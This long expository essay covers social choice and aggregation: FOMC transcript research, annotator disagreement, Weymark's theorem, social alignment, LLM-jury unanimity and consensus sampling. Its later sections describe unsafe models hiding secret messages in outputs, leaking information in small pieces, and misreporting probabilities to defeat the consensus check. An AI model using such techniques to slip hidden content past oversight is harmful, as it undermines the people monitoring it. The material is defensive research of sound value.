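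In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) studied the same years using software that sorts words into topics. They followed the 19 members serving when the rules changed. In the part of the meeting devoted to choosing a policy, the average member made 15.7% fewer statements and asked 29.4% fewer questions after 1993, but spoke 29.9% more words and used 44.6% more numbers. In other words, members responded to each other less and delivered more prepared remarks.

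These averages could have other causes. The economy changed over the period, and after 1993 the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. They reasoned that publication should affect newcomers more, because newcomers have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them.

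In the policy discussion, newer members did become more cautious. After publication began, a newcomer's questions fell by an estimated extra 52% of the pre-1993 average, compared with those of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, and statements fell by an extra 34%. The newcomer was also less likely to voice dissent. But in the earlier part of the meeting, where members describe the state of the economy, newcomers used more numbers and covered more topics, and they seem to have prepared more thoroughly. When the researchers repeated the analysis with an imaginary rule change in 1990, they found almost none of these differences.

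The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions and preparation. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics each member discussed, and this estimate did not fall significantly for the committee as a whole. When they used Meade and Stasavage's record of who disagreed, the difference between newer and more experienced members was not statistically significant.

To judge the overall effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by how closely a member's topics matched what others talked about later. Newer members gained influence after 1993, including on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting. Conformity could explain part of this gain, since the topics of a member who sticks to the committee's usual subjects will match the next discussion without having shaped it. But newer members' influence also rose within single meetings, which they now opened with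 a wider range of topics than before. The researchers conclude that the benefits of better preparation probably outweighed the loss of open debate, though they do not claim that US monetary policy improved.

Hansen and colleagues recommend that central banks look for disclosure rules that encourage preparation without stifling debate, and they give the Bank of England as an example. Its monetary policy committee met for two days, debating freely on the first and giving prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after an eight-year delay.

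Publication can also lead members to hold discussions outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit governors individually before meetings to explain which policy he favoured. These visits probably don't account for the results, which became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors and looked mainly at the presidents of the regional banks, who worked in other cities.

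### Whether readers average the results anyway

Someone who reads five separate scores may still need to make one decision. If they average the scores in their head, the panels with 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 look the same again. Panel members who expect this have the same reason to exaggerate as they would if the panel published an average. A member who thinks the answer deserves a 4 could give it a 5 to raise the reader's estimate.

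There is little direct evidence on how people use separate ratings or forecasts. Xu and colleagues asked survey participants to compare the outputs of two models, one trained on the distribution of labels and the other on majority labels. Participants found the first model's output a more reasonable description of the texts. But the survey showed both outputs as probabilities for each label, so it tested which probabilities people found more accurate, not whether people make better decisions with a distribution than with a single label.

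Greenspan's committee comes closer to a real test, because Hansen and colleagues describe him as in effect the single decision maker, advised by the other members. Newer members' topics became better predictors of his, which suggests that he paid attention to the content of individual opinions. If he had only counted how many members wanted higher or lower rates, the range of topics they raised should not have affected what he said later. However, he heard those opinions in person, could ask questions, and had far more experience interpreting such advice than someone looking at a table of ratings would.

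Some readers have no reason to average. A person choosing a film can follow the one critic who shares their taste. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that an international platform could use the same model with different annotators' predictions in different places, according to local values. Even a reader who has to make one choice for everybody can apply a rule that requires the separate scores, such as rejecting any answer that two people scored 1. Under that rule the first panel's answer passes and the second's fails. Publishing the scores separately therefore lets the reader, rather than the panel, choose how to combine them, but somebody still has to decide whose rule counts when readers disagree.

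### Length, privacy and small samples

If eleven reviewers each judge 100 comments, the full report has 1,100 entries, while a report of majority labels has 100. A person could still read 1,100 entries, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues mention a toxicity dataset with more than 8,000 annotators. A table with a column for each annotator would be too large to read, so large panels have to publish a summary, which will leave out some of the information that separate reporting was meant to keep.

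Reporting results separately also exposes the evaluators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that a model of someone's biases could embarrass or harm that person, especially on subjects such as hate speech. Removing names helps, but if a panel of eleven includes one doctor, a row for "doctors" shows that person's answer. The Fed publishes its members' interest-rate projections as dots without names, which gives them some protection, but readers can't tell whether the member with the highest projection for one year also has the highest for the next. A code such as "Annotator 7" links a person's answers without naming them, though someone who knows the annotator may recognise them from a long enough list of answers.

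Results for one person are also less certain than results for a panel. If a reviewer calls 30 of 100 randomly chosen comments offensive, their true rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 39%. Rare categories make this worse. In GoEmotions, 1.6% of labels on average marked fear, so someone who labelled 100 comments would have found one or two examples. Six of the 82 annotators had fewer than 100 labels in the training data, and some had no examples of a particular emotion.

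Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues consider one remedy, which is to keep only the annotators whom the model predicts best. But they warn that selecting or weighting annotators to match the majority more closely could remove the people who disagree with it most. The report would then leave out the minority views it was meant to preserve.

They also suggest clustering annotators who tend to agree, an approach that *Beyond Majority Voting* develops. Each cluster has more data than one person does, but its members no longer have separate results. Clusters based on people's answers at least start from real agreement, which demographic groups may not. Age and gender hardly helped Opt-ICL, which suggests that a person's demographic group can be a poor guide to what they think. If seven of ten older annotators call a joke offensive, reporting that "older people find it offensive" overrules the other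 three, just as a majority vote would.

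## What if only unanimous judgements count?

A panel can issue a joint statement without overruling anyone if it follows the unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only if every evaluator does. The eleven reviewers disagree about every pair of A, B and C. Four prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and five prefer A to C, so all three pairs stay unranked. If somebody adds the three slightly worse copies of C, the panel can report that C is better than its copies, but not how A or B compares with any of them. Adding copies therefore gives C no advantage over A or B.

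The unanimity rule can't produce a cycle as long as each reviewer's preferences are transitive. If everyone prefers x to y and y to z, then everyone also prefers x to z, so the group can't prefer z to x.

For this reason, a finite list always contains at least one option that no other option beats. If we start with any option and keep moving to one that everybody prefers, we can never return to an earlier option, so we eventually have to stop. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives this as one justification for studying partial rankings. The panel can at least draw up a shortlist, which here consists of A, B and C, without the copies. A shortlist helps if the task is to discard bad answers, but not if the panel has to publish a single answer.

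### Weymark's theorem

Arrow required the result to rank every pair of options. Weymark dropped that requirement but kept transitivity, unrestricted domain, independence and the Pareto condition. He proved that exactly one group of evaluators, which he called an oligarchy, then decides the ranking jointly. If all its members prefer x to y, the panel ranks x above y whatever the others think, so an oligarchy with only one member is a dictator. If two members disagree about a pair, the panel leaves that pair unranked, so each member has a veto.

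The proof starts like Arrow's. The whole panel is decisive by the Pareto condition, so there must be a smallest decisive group. Suppose Anna belongs to it and prefers A to B, while the rest of the group prefers B to A. We can choose the rankings so that:

- Anna ranks A, C, B.
- The rest of the group ranks B, A, C.
- Everyone outside the group puts C above B.

The whole group prefers A to C, so the result has A above C. If it also had B above A, then B would be above C by transitivity. But only the group without Anna prefers B to C, and everyone else disagrees. As in the first step of Arrow's proof, winning one pair against everyone else would make that smaller group decisive over every pair. This contradicts the assumption that Anna's group was the smallest decisive one, so the result can't have B above A. By the same reasoning, it can't have A above B if other members of the group disagree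 with Anna and prefer B.

Arrow's proof goes on to shrink the group to one person. This step relies on completeness to get from "A is not above C" to "A is below B". If the result may have gaps, A can be unranked against both B and C, and the group doesn't have to shrink.

Under Weymark's theorem, a panel can choose how many people share power, but the more people share it, the more pairs of options go unranked. If one of A's supporters and one of B's supporters form the oligarchy, the panel ranks B above C because they agree on it, even though two reviewers disagree. A supporter of A and a supporter of C agree only that A is better than B. If all three camps have a veto, the panel can't rank any pair. If the method must treat all evaluators equally, the oligarchy has to be the whole panel. If it must also satisfy a slightly stronger Pareto condition, which deals with evaluators who are indifferent,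 the unanimity rule is the only method left.

A panel could declare every disputed pair a tie instead of leaving it unranked, but the ties would be misleading. A would tie with both C and a copy of C that everyone agrees is worse than C. Weymark points out that if no evaluator is indifferent between any options, both approaches produce the same shortlist.

### Silence favours the default

An organisation still has to act when its panel reports no ranking. Suppose it already uses one of the three answers and will replace it only if every reviewer prefers another.

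| Answer already in use | Alternative with most support | Reviewers who prefer the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 6 of 11 | A stays |
| B | A | 7 of 11 | B stays |
| C | B | 9 of 11 | C stays |

Whoever chose the original answer has decided the outcome, much as the chair did by setting the order of the votes. No statement by the panel contradicts any reviewer's preference, but when C is in use, two reviewers prevail over nine who prefer B.

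The veto also gives reviewers a reason to lie. Suppose the default is to publish nothing, and every reviewer actually prefers each of the three answers to that. The panel can then publish any of them. But if one of A's supporters falsely claims to prefer no answer to B or C, A becomes the only answer that everyone reports preferring to the default. If one of B's supporters retaliates by rejecting A and C, the panel publishes nothing, which is the worst outcome for all eleven. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover the unanimity rule, because the rule doesn't always pick exactly one winner, but reviewers can still gain by lying.

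Unanimity also becomes less likely as a group grows. If each person independently has a 95% chance of preferring x to y, a panel of eleven is unanimous for x about 57% of the time, and a panel of 100 only 0.6% of the time. Allan Gibbard, who studied oligarchies of this kind around 1970, wrote that when everyone has a veto, decisions are "paralyzed by the slightest controversy" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins, 2016, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*).

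Duddy and Piggins would soften the veto by reporting a degree instead of a yes or no. In the simplest version, the degree to which A ranks above B is the share of evaluators who prefer A, here 7/11, or 0.64. A lone dissenter on a panel of eleven lowers the degree from 1 to 0.91 but doesn't eliminate the comparison. These degrees describe the panel more fully, but they don't make the choice easier. B ranks above C to degree 0.82 and C above A to degree 0.55, so anyone who acts on every degree above one half ends up with the majority cycle again. Duddy and Piggins also prove that under some definitions of transitivity for degrees, every member regains a full veto.

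### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Even unanimous agreement may not be worth much. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) discusses two men who both want to fight a duel because each expects to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that each man values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, so he values the duel at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Both prefer fighting, so the unanimity rule ranks the duel above peace. But fighting makes sense for a man only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%, and the two men's chances can't both be that high because they add up to 100%. If the men accepted the average of their beliefs, 50%, each would value the duel at −2.

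In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin calls agreement on a preference without agreement on the reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that it should not bind the group. Anna and Ben's shared wish for a referendum was spurious in this sense, since each expected to win it. So was the employees' unanimous opposition to buying the safety device, because each of the three gave a reason that the other two rejected. A table of rankings can't show whether unanimity is spurious, because it leaves out the reasons.

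Economists have proposed several tests for which agreements should count. Under the strict 2004 proposal, a group follows a unanimous preference only when its members share the relevant probabilities. If Anna thinks a treatment has a 90% chance of working, Ben thinks 60%, and both would try it at anything above 50%, their agreement doesn't count. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) requires only that some shared belief could justify the choice for everyone. Anna and Ben's agreement passes this test, because a belief of 75% would justify the treatment for both. The duel fails it, because no shared belief could justify fighting for both men. Ordinary trade also passes. If one person swaps an apple for another's orange because their tastes differ, neither has to be mistaken.

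Another approach is based on values instead of beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on a principle from Danan and colleagues, under which unanimity counts when people's tastes about the relevant outcomes do not conflict. For example, two doctors both want a patient to recover. One is 90% sure that the infection is bacterial, the other is 90% sure that it is parasitic, and each allows a 10% chance that it is viral. If a drug treats bacteria and parasites but not viruses, both recommend it. Although they disagree about the diagnosis, the drug has a 90% chance of working under any average of their beliefs. The duel does not meet this condition because each man wants the other to lose.

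The doctors' agreement would also be spurious by Mongin's description, since their reasons differ. That seems too strict if the only question is whether to give the drug, though the difference in reasons would matter if they also had to choose the next test. Panels that want to screen out agreements like the duel have to collect members' reasons or probabilities as well as their rankings, and they end up with even fewer unanimous findings.

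### An AI system bound only by what people agree on

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the idea of a partial ranking to AI. It distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of everyone it affects. Perfect social alignment would require society to rank every choice the system might face. Since Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory way to produce such a ranking in general, the paper proposes using only the part that society can clearly establish.

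If people agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about which of those two is better, the system must not choose B or C when A is available. When only B and C are available, it can choose either, because a system violates social alignment only if its choice contradicts the part of the ranking people agree on. Korinek and Balwit see human rights as a familiar example of this approach, because rights protect a few things that nearly everyone accepts and leave room for disagreement about the rest.

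They would also accept "near-universal agreement", for instance on saving lives or not discriminating against minorities. This makes the list of instructions longer but removes the guarantee that it is consistent. Suppose a judgement counts if ten of eleven panel members support it. Ten may prefer A to B and ten may prefer B to C, but if the two dissenters are different people, only nine may prefer A to C. The panel then ranks A above B and B above C, but can't rank A above C. With enough options, cycles can also return. If ten people rank ten options in the same circular order but each starts at a different option, nine of the ten prefer each option to the next one around the circle.

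Weymark's theorem implies that some failure of this kind is unavoidable under a near-unanimity rule, because the rule treats everyone equally but doesn't give each person a veto. A threshold also counts the few dissenters the same way whether they want to discriminate against a minority or belong to the minority that the policy would harm.

Korinek and Balwit do not claim to settle the remaining disputes. In some areas, such as product design and competition for customers, people agree that operators should be free to choose. Where any choice will be contentious, Korinek and Balwit leave it to governance to establish what society prefers. People may also disagree about which areas belong in which category. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a social network whose recommendation system increases both engagement and political polarization, which they call a failure of social alignment.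 By their definition, it is a failure only if society generally agrees that the extra polarization is worse than losing the extra engagement would be. If people don't agree, the operator can leave the system running.

Whoever decides which group's agreement counts also decides much of what the system may do. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a system that serves all of humanity would have fewer instructions than one that serves a club. A company's AI system can be aligned with the company's workers and shareholders while taking customers from a competitor, and society may accept this as fair competition.

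### When language models agree

On questions of fact, unanimity can be evidence that an answer is correct. If four models independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, they all agree only about 25% of the time, but when they do, they are right 97% of the time. As with Condorcet's jury theorem, this depends on the models making different mistakes.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question once without seeing the others' work. The questions came from MATH-500 and OlympiadBench (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge). Liu compared the accuracy of the panel's most common answer on all questions with its accuracy on the questions where all four models agreed.

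| Test | Accuracy on all questions | Share with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

On the 500 MATH-500 problems, requiring unanimity would withhold about 75 answers, of which 55 were right and 20 wrong, and would let through only two wrong answers. The policy is much less reliable on MMLU-Pro, where the panel agreed on 480 of 1,000 questions and was wrong on 143 of those. On GPQA, the panel agreed on only 26 of 198 questions, and the policy would withhold 53 of the 73 correct answers.

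The GPQA figure is uncertain because it depends on few questions. Liu examined the six unanimous errors and found that two were correct answers in a format the grader didn't recognise. Counting those as correct raises the accuracy to 85%. A third answer gave a quantity per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. The panel's overall scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro look low for models this strong, so the grader may have missed other correct answers.

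Liu traces the remaining errors to assumptions that the models share. In one physics question, for instance, all four set up the calculation in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. To estimate how often this happens, Liu multiplies two probabilities:

chance of a unanimous error = (chance that all *M* models are wrong) × *s*<sup>*M*</sup>

Adding models to the panel helps only if they don't share the same mistake. Suppose each of four models is wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.8% of questions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.47, the average Liu measured across five tests for models from different families, all four would be wrong on about 11%. How often they agree on a wrong answer also depends on *s*, the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the same wrong answer that the others tend to give. With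 that correlation, the panel agrees on a wrong answer to 0.7% of questions if *s* is 0.5, and to 7.5% if *s* is 0.9.

This also works when the answers aren't numbers or letters. Liu also had the models write programs and counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs for the same inputs. When all the programs agreed, 95.2% passed a separate set of tests, compared with 52.9% when they didn't.

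Repeated answers from one model are weaker evidence because their errors are correlated, at 0.68 in Liu's experiments. By Kohli's formula for effective votes, eight such answers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical system that relies on this kind of agreement. The system samples eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B. If they differ, it retrieves medical documents, shows the model its earlier answers and asks again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds.

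Wang and colleagues measured how well the final level of agreement separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Final agreement scored 0.512 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The system stops as soon as it reaches unanimity, and its later prompts push the model to converge, so nearly every answer ends up with full agreement. Agreement was more informative in the first round, before any of this pressure, when it scored 0.677. The longer the system took to agree, the less reliable it was. By the fourth round, 58.2% of the answers it settled on were wrong.

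Even unanimous first-round answers were unreliable. All eight samples agreed on 746 MedQA questions, or 59% of the total, and were wrong on 100 of them. On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, they were unanimous on 29% of questions and wrong on 79% of those.

Wang and colleagues tried to find which unanimous answers were wrong by searching for evidence against each one and asking the model to reconsider. On MedQA, the model abandoned 14.0% of its wrong answers and 4.2% of its right ones. Because right answers were far more common, it abandoned 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. Withholding all of these would reduce the error rate only from 13.4% to about 12%.

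Wang and colleagues also checked whether the eight explanations supported each other, much as Mongin would ask whether people agree for the same reasons. This check alone did only slightly better than chance, at 0.587. It worked better combined with the share of samples whose answer stayed the same after the counter-evidence was added. The combined rule answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. To set the cut-off, they needed questions with known answers from the same test. When they pooled questions from two medical tests, they could not find a cut-off that met any of their error limits.

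## How does consensus sampling work?

In consensus sampling, one model writes an output, and the algorithm releases it only if enough other models were reasonably likely to have written it too. This is a looser kind of agreement than requiring models' answers to match, which works for multiple-choice questions and short calculations but not for essays or programs, because two models almost never write exactly the same text.

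Consensus sampling targets hidden harms, such as secret messages in ordinary-looking pictures. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that inspecting an output cannot always reveal these harms, but the probabilities that models assign to the output provide additional evidence. In a talk on the method, Adam Kalai uses the example of a picture of a cat. A person can't say how likely they were to draw exactly that picture, but an AI model can calculate how likely it was to produce it. If one model gives the picture a far higher probability than another does, that is a reason to be suspicious.

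### The median of several models

Suppose three models can respond to a prompt with output a, b or u. Output u is unsafe and Model 3 always writes it, but the people running the models don't know either of these things.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 40% | 0% | 33.3% | 40% |
| b | 39% | 59% | 0% | 32.7% | 39% |
| u | 1% | 1% | 100% | 34.0% | 1% |

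Picking a model at random would produce u 34% of the time, because a single model can greatly raise the mean, though not the median. The medians add up to 80%, and rescaling them to 100% gives u a probability of only 1.25%.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. The overlap of a group of models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any of the models gives each output. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 40% + 39% + 1% = 80%. If most of the models are safe, the median method's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. Here, that limit is 2% / 0.8 = 2.5%.

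When most of the models are safe, the median probability for any output lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it. The medians of the unsafe outputs therefore add up to at most the safe models' combined risk, and the medians of all outputs add up to at least the overlap. Dividing the first bound by the second proves the limit.

### The algorithm

Kalai and colleagues don't know an efficient way to sample from the median distribution, and its guarantee fails unless most of the models are safe. Consensus sampling avoids both problems. The operator has *k* models, assumes that *s* of them are safe, and sets a maximum number of tries, *R*.

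1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it write an output.
2. Calculate how likely each of the *k* models was to write that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the mean of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the mean of all *k*.
4. After a rejection, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain.

The fraction in step 3 can't exceed 1. It is close to 1 when the models give the output similar probabilities, and close to 0 when nearly all the probability comes from a few of them. With *s* = 2 and *R* = 5, the three models produce these results.

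| Output | Chance of drawing it | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of accepting it | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 33.3% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 45.7% |
| b | 32.7% | 19.5% | 59.7% | 44.6% |
| u | 34.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| No answer | | | | 7.5% |

On each try, the chance of returning *a* is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it, or 33.3% × 60% = 20%. This equals the mean of its two smallest probabilities, and the same holds for every output because the mean of all *k* cancels in the multiplication. Adding the chances for the three outputs gives a 40.5% chance that a try succeeds, so the chance that all five tries fail is 0.595<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.5%.

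### Why the risk is limited

For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one of them is at most *R* times the mean risk of the safest *s* models. The chance that one try returns a given output is the mean of the *s* smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed the mean for any *s* models chosen in advance. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk on one try is at most the mean risk of the chosen models, and we can choose the safest *s*. Since there are at most *R* tries, the total risk is at most *R* times that mean.

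In the example, the limit is 5 × 1% = 5%, about twice the actual risk.

| Maximum tries | Abstention | Actual risk | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% |

The proof works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" or recognise an unsafe output. But it only limits the risk to a multiple of the safe models' risk, which is useful only if their risk is tiny. In his talk, Adam Kalai suggests that today's models might have a 5% chance of giving in to a jailbreak, and a limit of ten times that would be of very little use. He expects the method to help with harms that a safe model would almost never cause by accident, such as writing text that happens to contain a particular secret message.

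Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information secret messages can leak. The algorithm's results are the same as if the safe models had written *R* outputs and an adversary had then chosen to return one of them or none. The adversary has *R* + 1 choices, so it can convey at most log<sub>2</sub>(*R* + 1) bits, or about 2.6 bits when *R* is 5.

These limits apply to each prompt separately. With a 2.3% risk per prompt, the chance of at least one unsafe output reaches about 50% after 30 independent prompts. An adversary can also send a long message in small pieces.

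The median method had a lower risk in the example, 1.25% compared with 2.3%, but an algorithm that doesn't know which outputs or models are safe has to guard against every possibility. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a smaller multiple of the safest models' risk than 1 divided by the chance that a try succeeds. In the example this minimum is 1/0.405, or 2.47, and the median method's multiple is 2.5. Consensus sampling reaches the minimum if it keeps trying until it accepts something. With a limited number of tries, no other method can abstain less often without a weaker guarantee.

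### What determines how often it abstains

The chance of abstaining is (1 − *Z*)<sup>*R*</sup>, where *Z* is the chance that one try succeeds. An unsafe model can lower *Z* by giving zero probability to everything the safe models would write, as Model 3 does. But the unsafe model supplies only one of the three probabilities for each output, so the second smallest is never below the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. *Z* is therefore at least half the safe models' overlap. In the example, this lower bound is 40%, and *Z* is 40.5%.

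For larger panels with a safe majority, Kalai and colleagues prove that *Z* is at least the overlap among whichever *k* − *s* + 1 safe models agree best, divided by *s*. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of only 20%, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9<sup>*R*</sup>. Guaranteeing an answer at least 95% of the time would then take 29 tries, which raises the limit on risk to 29 times the safe models' risk.

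The choice of *s* also matters, and it has to be a guess because nobody knows how many models are safe. The example shows the effect of other guesses when *R* is 5.

| Models assumed safe | Abstention | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 34.0% |

Assuming that all three models are safe means accepting every draw, so the risk is that of a model picked at random. Assuming that only one is safe doubles the risk compared with *s* = 2, although it sounds more cautious. An output then needs a positive probability from all three models, and *u* is the only output that has one. The algorithm rarely answers, and every answer it gives is unsafe. The risk is still within the guaranteed limit of 5%, which is five times the safest model's 1% risk.

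Consensus sampling can also be more dangerous than picking a model at random. If Model 2 also always wrote u, the algorithm with *s* = 2 would return u about 97% of the time, compared with 67% for a random pick. This is a realistic concern because language models' errors are highly correlated. Kalai and colleagues expect models trained by different groups in different ways to fail more independently, but such models are also less likely to overlap.

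Operators must also be sure that the probabilities are correct. Suppose Model 3's output was always u, but its reported probability of producing u was only 1%. The algorithm would then accept u every time it was drawn, and the risk would rise to about 46%. Kalai and colleagues exclude such false reports from their analysis. Operators who run the models themselves can prevent this mismatch by drawing each output from the same probabilities they use in step 2.

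### Copyright and the problem of long texts

Kalai and colleagues adapted consensus sampling from a method for preventing AI models from copying their training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, divide the data into two parts so that each copyrighted work appears in only one. They train a model on each part, give every output the lower of its two probabilities, and rescale. Each work is missing from one model's training data, so that model would reproduce it only by coincidence.

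Suppose each model copies a work from its own data half the time and otherwise writes the same kind of original text as the other model. Neither would write the other's copied work, so the lower of the two models' probabilities is zero for both works, and the combined model writes only original text. In general, the combined model's chance of copying a work is at most the chance of a coincidence divided by the overlap.

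Vyas and colleagues tested a related method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They added many copies of two other images, so that the copies made up about 2% of the training set, and a model trained on everything reproduced both images. They then trained two more models on separate parts of the data, and rejected any picture to which the first model assigned a vastly higher probability than at least one of these two did. This removed 3.5% of the pictures, and none of the 2,000 they sampled from the filtered model was a copy.

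They also trained pairs of language models on separate texts and compared each pair's predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word). For the larger pair, with 350 million parameters per model, the average disagreement was 0.228 bits, which corresponds to an overlap of about 85%. If the overlap shrank by that factor at every token, it would be about one in seven million after 100 tokens, and an algorithm that judges whole texts would reject almost everything.

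Vyas and colleagues avoid this by taking the lower probability and rescaling at every token, so the combined model can always continue. Each rescaling slightly weakens the guarantee. After 100 tokens, the combined model could be up to about seven million times as likely to write a given text as the model that never saw the work. This matters little for copying, because the chance of reproducing a particular 100-token passage by coincidence is far smaller than one in seven million. But the guarantee would be useless against a harm that a safe model causes once in a million texts, because it would allow the combined model to cause that harm every time.

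Kalai and colleagues consider low overlap a central limitation, but they argue that overlap may fall more slowly than in this calculation. Two models may tend to use different styles of punctuation, but a model given the first half of a text will probably continue in the style already there, even if it would usually use another. They expect much more overlap when the answer is short and tightly specified, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. For longer outputs, they suggest having a small, trusted model write the text with short hints from more capable models. Operators could also multiply the acceptance probability by a fixed factor, capping the result at 1, but this weakens the guarantee by the same factor. They have not tested any of these suggestions experimentally.

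*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet Vyas and colleagues' copyright standard and still let users obtain exact copies. The standard limits what one prompt can do if the prompt is independent of the training data. It doesn't protect against a series of prompts, or against a single prompt that draws on a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't cover.

### Experiments with hidden messages

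The 2026 revision of Kalai and colleagues' paper includes two small experiments, both with three sources and *s* = 2. In one, the sources produced random strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose every bit with equal probability, the other produced a one 52% of the time, and the unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. Kalai and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each value of *R* from 1 to 5. Longer messages got through less often, and more tries led to fewer abstentions.

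A one-bit message appears by chance in half of all strings, so the algorithm is unlikely to reject a string for containing it. By the formulas above, five tries would return a string with the message about 70% of the time, which is slightly worse than picking a source at random. For a 16-bit message, the figure is less than 0.01%. At that length, the algorithm would abstain about 56% of the time with one try and 6% with five.

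The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources sampled from the model in the ordinary way, and a third used it to hide a 20-digit number in an image that looked normal. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images.

| Method | Abstention | Images with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Source picked at random | 0% | 33% |
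| Consensus sampling, 1 try | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 2 tries | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 3 tries | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 4 tries | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 12% even when the observed rate is 0%. The test was also easy. The unsafe source was simple to tell apart because it gave a probability of 1 to its own image and 0 to every other. The two ordinary sources came from the same model, so they overlapped completely and half of all tries should succeed. The formula then gives abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, all within the experiment's margins of error. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the algorithm behaves as predicted. It doesn't show whether separately trained models would overlap enough for the method to be practical.

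### Versions that answer more often

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) replaces abstention with a fallback. The algorithm stores the outputs it rejects. If every try fails, it shortlists up to *s* outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the output with the highest total.

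They prove that the risk is at most the original limit plus the chance of reaching the fallback times the chance that the fallback is unsafe. They expect this extra term to be negligible with many tries, but it can matter with few. In our example, the fallback compares outputs by their largest probability. For u this is 100%, so the algorithm returns u whenever it is on the shortlist. The total risk rises from 2.3% to about 4% or 6%, depending on whether an output rejected twice takes up two places on the list.

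Cui and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated panels, using probabilities taken from small language models. They report a "safe rate", the share of requests for which the final response came from a safe model. With a minority of unsafe models, the safe rate was 82.9% for their version with the fallback and 20.4% for consensus sampling. Consensus sampling's rate was low largely because it abstained on 71.8% of requests, and abstentions lower the safe rate. The new version is much more useful, but it returned an unsafe model's response more than twice as often, on 17.1% of requests compared with 7.8% for consensus sampling.

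Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested consensus sampling on language models. They trained two models to end every response with a joke, which represented a useful skill the models shared. They also trained each model to begin its responses with its own label, which represented an unwanted habit. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, because each response started with a label that the other model would hardly ever write.

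Like Vyas and colleagues, they then combined the models by taking the lower of the two probabilities for each token. This removes a disputed word without discarding the whole response. They used the combined predictions to write new training examples and trained a fresh model on them. The new model ended 94.1% of its 320 responses with a joke and never used either label. Running one model also takes much less compute than running several for every word.

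Requiring all the models to agree can remove useful behaviour too. When only three of four models had learned to tell jokes, their combined predictions produced no jokes in 128 responses. Narang and colleagues then used the third-highest probability for each token instead of the lowest, so that agreement among three models was enough, and 104 of 128 responses contained jokes. But the same rule also allows harmful behaviour that three models share. In a test with medical questions, bad advice appeared in 1 of 80 responses when one model had learned to give it, and in 36 of 80 when three had.

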